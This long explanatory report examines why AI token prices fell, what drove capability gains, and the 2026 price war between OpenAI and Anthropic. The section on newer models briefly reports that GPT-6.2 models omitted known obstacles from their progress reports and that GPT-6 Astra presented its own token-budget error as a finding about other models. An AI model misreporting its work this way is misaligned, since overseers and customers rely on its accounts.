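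The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that were poor value, the fall in price on the science questions shrank to 1.2-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 gives 0.85, which would suggest that algorithms had got worse. They argue that developers design many models for speed or other kinds of work, so a poor price on one test doesn't mean the technology has gone backwards. That is reasonable, but the threefold figure then describes the best-value models, not open-weight models in general.

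Other estimates vary as well. The LessWrong version compared older and newer models at the prices hosts were charging in mid-2025, when all of them could use the same generation of chips. This removes most of the effect of hardware without estimating it. Its estimates ranged from three- to twelvefold a year, depending on the method. Gundlach and colleagues support their threefold figure by citing a study of AI on local devices by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. But that gain took two years, so it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year.

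A more recent finding suggests that the method may understate chips' contribution. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, called agentic inference, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. According to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It assumes an agent with 262,000 cached tokens of earlier text and about 1,000 new tokens per request.

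Both totals grew partly because companies bought more chips. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 removes that effect and leaves a roughly 1.8-fold increase in the agent work the chips could do per unit of raw arithmetic. Most of the improvement came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak computing power. Agent work depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, which arithmetic per dollar doesn't measure.

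If chips improved by an extra factor of 1.8 in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the hardware factor would be about 2.5 a year and the factor for algorithms would drop from 3.2 to 1.8. This is only an illustration, because the periods barely overlap and the science questions are much shorter than an agent's history. Epoch's index also measures potential output, and when its researchers tested one of the Blackwell chips with the model Kimi K3, the output was about half the prediction. Part of the hardware gain comes from support for low-precision numbers, which helps only if the model uses them, so the effects of chips and algorithms can't be fully separated. Threefold a year is a fair central estimate for algorithms, but the evidence would also fit a twofold gain.

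### Which savings can happen again

Algorithms have cut costs in very different ways, so even a reliable figure for their total savings would not show how long the gains can last. The table sorts the mechanisms by how they work.

| Mechanism | Can it repeat? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner profit margins | No | Once the margin is zero, further cuts mean a loss on every sale |
| Lower precision | Very little | Many models have already gone from 16 bits to 4 |
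| Batching and better use of chips | Up to a ceiling, though each new chip needs new tuning | The chip's rated speed |
| Speculative decoding | Up to a ceiling | Wrong guesses and the chip's spare arithmetic capacity |
| Shorter reasoning | Up to a ceiling for any one task | The steps the task really needs |
| Training small models for longer | With shrinking returns | The extra training cost and how much a small model can learn |
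| Distillation | Once for each stronger model | Somebody has to build the stronger model |
| Mixture-of-experts and attention designs | Yes, if researchers find better ones | The minimum useful size of an expert; information lost in compression |
| Better chips | Yes, with each generation | The size of the next step |

Savings that can only go so far may account for much of the recent progress. Reducing a model's precision from 16 bits to 4 can make it about four times as cheap to run, and speculative decoding can as much as double its output. Together they could produce an eightfold saving, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. In practice the savings overlap, and nobody has measured how much each one contributed. Once sellers have adopted both techniques, another eightfold gain will have to come from elsewhere.

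Even the mechanisms that can repeat don't deliver the same gain each time. According to Epoch's model, Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much agent work as the previous generation's H200, while the next chip, the VR200, can do about 2.2 times as much as the GB300.

OpenAI argues that AI itself will speed up the search for savings, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote many of the improved kernels and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model. The company's results give this some support, but its later figures show how much the work still depends on people. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs.

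### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

Falling costs don't seem to explain every price cut. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026, Axios) reported that token prices had plunged during the year while GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, had become more expensive to rent.

*NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The figures come from the data company Ornn, via Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for the H100 and B200 first fell to about 23% below their January level, then started to recover in April and May.

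Exact GPU rents are uncertain. In mid-October, an index of completed deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Demand is a likely cause of the increase. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. Epoch AI expected tokens from large models to become more expensive if these trends continued. Memory is in especially short supply. SemiAnalysis, which tests AI chips, reports that long agent conversations can strain the chips' fast memory, forcing operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory or disk.

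Phillips concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. Chip rents and token prices alone don't prove this, because a chip now produces more tokens per hour than it used to. That may be partly why rents have risen, since a chip that produces more tokens is worth more to whoever rents it. Also, companies that bought their chips earlier or rented them on long contracts don't pay the current rent.

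Still, a host that does pay the higher rent would have needed about four times as many tokens from each chip by October as in April to keep its margin. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, showing that the average price of a token fell to 43% of its April level by October. Over roughly the same months, H100 rents rose about 75%, from about 23% below their January level to 35% above it. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would provide only about 1.7 times as many tokens in six months. Newer chips could supply some of the rest. Otherwise, customers must have moved to smaller models, which lowers the average price by itself, or the host's margin must have shrunk.

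### The price war

Margins probably did shrink. OpenAI was considering large price cuts by June 2026 and expected Anthropic to make them too, according to Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Altman had called the cost of AI "a huge issue" for corporate customers, and both companies had just filed confidentially to go public. The main cuts to standard prices followed between July and September.

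| Date in 2026 | Model | Old price per million tokens, input / output | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 21 August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, for three months |
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, successor to Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

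Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *What AI slowdown?*, that the two September releases came within hours of each other. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and halved its price for cached text to 5% of the input price, the same ratio as for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, says costs for customers of the leading American companies had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July, according to Silicon Data's index of token prices.

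Chinese open-weight models added to the pressure to cut prices. DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash since April for 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. Luna originally cost seven times as much for input and 21 times as much for output. According to Realtid, Luna performed about as well as V4 Flash at its highest setting but still cost nearly twice as much per task after the 80% cut.

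In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI explained Luna's price cut differently, saying it was passing on efficiency gains. But the two gains it quantified, a 20% lower serving cost and 15% more tokens from the same computing, together reduce costs by about 30%, which is less than the price cut. If costs fell by no more than about 30% and Luna's new price still covered them, its original gross margin must have been at least 71%. Otherwise, OpenAI either had large savings it didn't quantify or began selling Luna at a loss.

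The pattern of the cuts also suggests that competition played a part. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the model with the cheapest competitors, by 80%, cut Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Improvements shared by all three models can't explain such different cuts, although Luna may have had savings of its own.

Anthropic's price cut in September has a clearer link to costs. According to Woolf, the company said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5 and that it set the price accordingly. It didn't say how much it saved, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from lower costs.

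Some list prices went up. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Their input price was twice that of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. The new models were larger and more capable, so the price of existing abilities did not rise. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 after an introductory offer, but in August it made the lower price permanent.

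### Are sellers charging less than their costs?

In May 2026 Simback told Daily Sabah that the era of "subsidized intelligence" was beginning to end, because AI companies now needed to make money. Outsiders can't easily check whether these companies had been selling below cost, since they generally don't publish what it costs them to serve a token.

The available evidence suggests that per-token prices usually cover the cost of computing. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models have a gross margin of about 50% and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. Prices from independent hosts are further evidence. Many companies compete to run open-weight models they did not develop, and few can afford to lose money on every request for years, so if their prices stay low, their costs are probably low too.

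An AI company can charge customers more than it costs to serve them and still lose money. Suppose it sells $10 billion of tokens, spends $5 billion on the computing to serve them, and spends another $8 billion on research and training. Its gross margin is 50%, but it loses $3 billion. Investors cover that loss, which helps pay for new models. If they stop, the company can raise its prices, but it can also spend less on the next model.

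AI companies are most likely to sell below cost through flat monthly subscriptions, because a heavy user can consume more computing than the fee covers. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reduced its usage limits at peak hours to manage demand. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models*, AI companies are moving from flat subscriptions to charging by use, which has raised costs for some businesses even as token prices fell. Subsidies may well partly explain why those businesses paid less before.

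### How far margins can take prices

Sellers can lower prices without cutting costs only until their margin is gone. A seller with a 50% margin can halve its price, one with an 80% margin can cut it to a fifth, and a tenfold cut requires a 90% margin. The 2.5-fold annual effect of competition in the mathematics estimate would use up a 60% margin in one year, and three years at that pace would require a starting margin of about 94%. Gundlach and colleagues point out that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer. A seller can cut prices further by selling at a loss, but then it loses more money the more it sells.

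Price cuts that come from thinner margins can also reverse. If a seller goes from charging half its costs to earning a 50% margin, its price quadruples with no change in the technology. Higher chip rents can raise prices too, and they affect every host that rents its chips. Savings from better algorithms are more secure, because techniques such as 4-bit weights and speculative decoding still work if investors stop funding losses.

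Open-weight models limit how much any one seller can charge for abilities those models already have, because customers can switch to a host that charges close to cost. They offer less protection against high prices for newer abilities. For example, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. During those months, sellers of closed models compete only with one another.

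## What made AI more capable?

The best AI models can now finish much longer and harder tasks than those of a few years ago. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That is about ten doublings over six years, or a thousandfold increase.

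To get these figures, METR times experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person takes, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

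When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). But the larger set is now also too easy for the best models. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its charts therefore can't reliably show whether the strongest models have kept improving at the earlier pace.

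The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, because Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which is not a percentage and has no natural maximum. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small mean little. By October, Fable 5.1 had a score of 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

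### More computation

A developer can improve a language model by training a larger network on more text, which takes more computation. Researchers describe the return on that computation with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs:

error = floor + A × C^(−α)

The error, which researchers call loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and A and α are constants. The error has a floor because text is never fully predictable. For example, no model can be certain which word follows "My favourite colour is". The rest of the error shrinks as computation grows, and the exponent α determines how quickly.

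With an exponent of 0.05, multiplying the computation by *k* multiplies the reducible error by *k*^(−0.05). Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. Even reducing it by 10% takes about eight times as much.

The computation needed to halve the error depends heavily on the exponent, and estimates of it vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 for modern models trained for the study. It also cites 0.154 from a DeepMind team that used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. The last column of the table assumes that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that paper cites for notable models.

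| Exponent | Computation needed to halve the reducible error | Time needed at 4.1-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 times as much | 10 years |
| 0.093 | 1,700 times as much | 5 years |
| 0.154 | 90 times as much | 3 years |

All three rows show steeply diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the contrast between these poor returns and AI's impressive progress the "scaling paradox". He reads scaling laws as evidence that scaling is an inefficient way to improve models, though people often cite them as a reason for optimism. Models improved quickly because developers increased training resources at an extraordinary rate.

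A common reply is that a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful. The error in the formula is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict or don't matter much. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem depends on one token, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 99%. The solution goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right, but the average error falls by only about 0.005, compared with typical values of 2 or 3.

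Small gains in reliability also make a large difference over a long job. If a job has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes less than 1% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 61%. METR's researchers attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes.

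The record is consistent with the reply. With an exponent of 0.093, six years of 4.1-fold annual growth in computation would cut the reducible error by slightly more than half, while time horizons grew about a thousandfold over a similar period. Other improvements also lengthened the horizons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation. Ord's point about cost still stands, because each further cut in error of the same proportion multiplies the computation required by the same factor. The formula also doesn't predict which abilities the next cut will bring.

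Theories partly explain why the error follows a power law, and most of them start from the structure of the data. Michaud and colleagues, for example, suppose that a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge, starting with those that are useful most often. If their usefulness falls off in a regular way, from a few pieces that come up constantly to a great many that almost never do, the total error follows a power law. But these theories rest on simplified assumptions, and researchers still find the exponent and the floor for real language models by fitting them to experiments. The relationship also doesn't have to be a power law. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues, who found that the error can fall exponentially, which is faster, if developers select the training data well enough. Scaling laws are therefore well supported within the range that researchers have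 tested, but using them far outside that range is extrapolation.

### Better algorithms

Developers have also found ways to reach the same error with less computation, which is called improving algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of language models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times per year. Because the estimate comes from comparing finished models, it doesn't identify which inventions were responsible.

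To find those inventions, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, in which they changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computation it then took to reach the same error. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The largest gains came from the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, and from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. The common schedules for changing the size of the weight adjustments during training performed almost equally well.

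The gains also overlapped. The product of the individual gains was a 21.7-fold predicted improvement over an older type of network, but a model that combined all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies, with a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

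Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory) was a leading design for language models before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, while a transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, then fitted a scaling law to the best results for each type.

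The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in computation. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times at a lower one. Extending the same curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. Removing four improvements that developers had made to the transformer since 2017 lowered its exponent only slightly, to 0.089, so those improvements save about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

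Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing computation differently between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built a model called Chinchilla, concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this case. Gundlach and colleagues used the fitted formulas to calculate the benefit of switching to the second rule, without training new models. The benefit grows with the computing budget but stays below tenfold across much of the range in use.

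The next table gives their estimates for a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The shares are calculated on a log scale because the three gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
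| All of them together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho's figure is still 6.5 times larger than the total. Data selection and many small inventions could explain the difference, but Ho's figure may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that such estimates are biased because models with newer methods also tended to use more computation, and that correcting for this could shrink the estimates by about a factor of ten.

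### Progress that comes from growing budgets

If a method's benefit grows with scale, efficiency can appear to improve every year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that have the same design but use more computation each year. Compared with LSTMs, the models become about 63% more efficient a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with computation. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are twice as efficient in every year, so their measured progress is zero. Both results are correct because each measures progress against a different older method.

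Forecasters often treat computation and algorithms as separate causes and multiply their annual growth rates. If much of the measured gain in algorithms came from using the transformer, invented in 2017, at ever larger scale, that calculation partly counts the growth in computation twice. A limit on computation would then slow algorithmic progress too.

The experiments suggest that developers with small budgets have gained much less. For training runs of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period. They put the gain from Moore's law over ten years at 32-fold, so a small developer may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms. An invention of this kind can also look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers may need a lot of computation to discover that it works.

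The study's main weakness is that its experiments were much smaller than the training runs they are used to explain. Its largest models have 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is on the order of 100,000 times the experiments' computation. When results are extrapolated that far, a small change in an exponent has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed to a result they had measured, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With a less cautious method, it ranged from 17-fold to over two million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

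Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might reduce the difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how LSTMs scale. They also don't know whether developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. If many didn't, they gained less from switching to Chinchilla's rule than the table shows.

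The study also includes no experiments with different training texts, so it doesn't measure how much better data helped. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a large comparison by Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own collection of web text, although most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. Newer collections may have helped more. Comparisons are difficult because a model's error also depends on the text used to test it. A model with a lower error on simple, repetitive text isn't necessarily better than one tested on harder text.

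The experiments also stop at inventions from 2023, so they say nothing about reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the two best-known changes since then.

### Practice and longer reasoning

Predicting text teaches a model what people have written, including their mistakes. With reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems to solve and adjust its weights so that successful attempts become more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which can do better on a hard problem by using more computation to answer it, without changing their weights.

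Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in computation for the initial, text-prediction stage of training. However, each answer costs considerably more, so buyers get part of the gain by paying more for better answers.

Progress sped up around the time these methods spread. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that time horizons have doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before. According to the post, the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The cost of computation did not grow any faster during the acceleration, so a change in methods is a plausible cause.

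The post argues that the faster pace probably won't last. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can do ten times as much of it by increasing the total budget by 9%. When it takes half, the same tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the budget. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow much faster than the total budget only while its share is small. The post expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, but said that AI could also speed up research and accelerate progress further. It also cites Ord's view that longer reasoning was the main driver of recent gains, which would imply a slowdown too, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has disputed that view.

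The post looked to 2026 for evidence to settle the question, but METR's 16-hour limit has made its measurements less useful for this. METR says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. To some readers of the post, growth in the stricter 80% time horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower rate after o3, but METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. These readers were also using values from before March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its calculations.

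### Where newer models are worse

All these causes have raised the best scores, but a new model can still be worse than an older one at something a customer cares about. GPT-6 Astra set an Epoch record in mathematics with a score of 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A company that chose its programming model by the overall index would have picked Astra, even though Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering.

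OpenAI has reported that its own products got worse in some ways. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the company's safety report on the two GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI described them as its most capable so far for cybersecurity, but they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, had also declined, so OpenAI changed when the models refuse risky requests. For a customer who can't check everything an agent does, less honest progress reports can cancel out a gain in skill.

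In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback he saw was negative. This is his reading of other people's reactions rather than a controlled test, but Altman conceded part of the point, saying that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

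A developer could also build a more capable model and decide not to sell it. A more skilled agent can do more damage if it exceeds its permissions, so greater capability can be a reason to delay a release.

These cases count against the idea that every new version is better for every user. Someone who relies on a particular strength of an old model can lose it in an upgrade, and can go back only if the developer still offers the old version. The highest score that any model has reached doesn't fall, though, even if the next model is worse.

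Tests on real jobs show that models with high scores can still be far from dependable. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index, on tasks that its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the criteria that would apply to a colleague. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens,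 so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

These results don't show that progress has stopped. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the remaining ones will make AI look unready however much it improves. The tasks also come from one research organisation, so the results may not apply to other workplaces.

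The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Progress has been rapid, though from a low base, and some of it came from better software around the models rather than the models themselves.

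Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 before its release and found that its abilities were still uneven, a pattern he called the jagged frontier. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he wrote that the model still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. These gaps are no longer simple errors, he wrote, and have become harder to describe.

In Epoch's October test, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgment. Reinforcement learning may be one reason. A computer can check whether a program runs, so developers can train a model on millions of programming attempts. A person usually has to judge whether a research plan is worth carrying out or a chart makes its point, so training on those tasks is slower and more expensive.

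## Does the best AI also get cheaper?

The best available model has become more expensive to use, even as the price of a given level of ability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. In the same data, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

The price of a given level of capability can fall while the price of the best model rises, because the best model is a different product each year. Suppose the best model gets 60% of a test's questions right, and running the test costs $100. A year later, a small model gets 60% for $20, while the new best model gets 75% and costs $300. A score of 60% now costs a fifth as much, but running the test on the best model costs three times as much.

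METR (2026) describes each model by a curve that gives its score at every level of spending. The fixed-capability price is the lowest spending at which any model reaches a chosen score. The frontier price is roughly the spending beyond which the best model's score improves little. A new model can reach the old model's scores for less money and then keep improving at spending levels well above the point where the old model would have stopped improving.

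In the example, a score of 75% was not available at any price in the first year. METR cites work by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks, more reliably, rather than by becoming more efficient. A buyer who is happy with last year's standard therefore doesn't pay more when the frontier price rises.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning probably accounts for more of it, because list prices per token for the top models have not risen. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost somewhat less than o1's did. But the number of tokens used per task can grow enormously. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

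The range of 3- to 18-fold is based on very few models, because few set a record. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of the best performers has seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two tests. The period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which may have raised costs in a single large step.

Cottier argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that an expensive run of the best model gives early warning of what many people will soon be able to do cheaply. He estimates that thorough, timely testing of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

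### How much of the progress came from spending more

If better scores come with bigger bills, developers may simply have bought some of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues examined this by fitting two equations to the same models:

logit(score) = constant + *a* × time

logit(score) = constant + *b* × time + *c* × log(cost of the run)

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the score nears 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. *a* measures how fast scores rise each year regardless of what the models cost to run, and *b* measures how fast they rise among models that cost the same. If *b* is much smaller than *a*, much of the progress came with higher spending.

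| Test | Models | Data points | *a* | *b* | *b* as a share of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| Mock AIME | Best value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Mock AIME | Record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 132% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 77% |

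Among the best-value models, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast once cost was held fixed. The yearly gain in log-odds fell from 1.30 (*a*) to 0.68 (*b*). A year of progress would take a model from 50% to 79% at the first rate, but only to 66% at the second.

The finding that spending accounts for half of the progress applies only to that test and that group of models. In mathematics and software, most of the progress remains after adjusting for cost. Among the record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost changes nothing, though seven data points are too few to separate the effects of time and cost. The equations also can't show that spending caused the higher scores, since expensive models may also have been better trained.

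Gundlach and colleagues also looked at the best score available under a fixed budget, with similar results. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of cheap models levelled off. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run could match the score a one-dollar model had reached about three months earlier. The researchers suggest that mathematics and software gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make answers more expensive.

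### The dispute over longer reasoning

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning raises the cost of answers. He thinks it improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money each time a model answers.

Part of his evidence is a comparison between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and Sonnet 3.6, which it was probably based on. When both models used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

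Ord then compares the returns to the two kinds of spending, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much computing to answer, its score on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take two successive 100-fold increases in computing for reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

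Ord expects such increases to become too expensive as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget. Longer reasoning would then be the main way left to turn more computing into better results.

Ord has also asked whether the cost of AI agents is rising exponentially. He divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon, the longest task it can complete half the time, by the hours a skilled person would need. Using a METR chart of time horizons against cost, he finds that each model's lowest cost is between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Models cost more near the limit of their ability. At its time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work.

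A model also fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. Someone who can recognise a correct result and retries until they get one would pay for two attempts on average, which would double o3's cost to $700 an hour.

Ord reads the chart as showing that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. This is weak evidence of a trend over time, because the chart covers only a few models and Ord did not plot their hourly costs against their release dates. METR also estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from o1's prices, and Ord suspects those estimates are too high. He calls the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate.

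Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that harder tasks often need longer reasoning, which can be expensive at first, but he doubts that it stays expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

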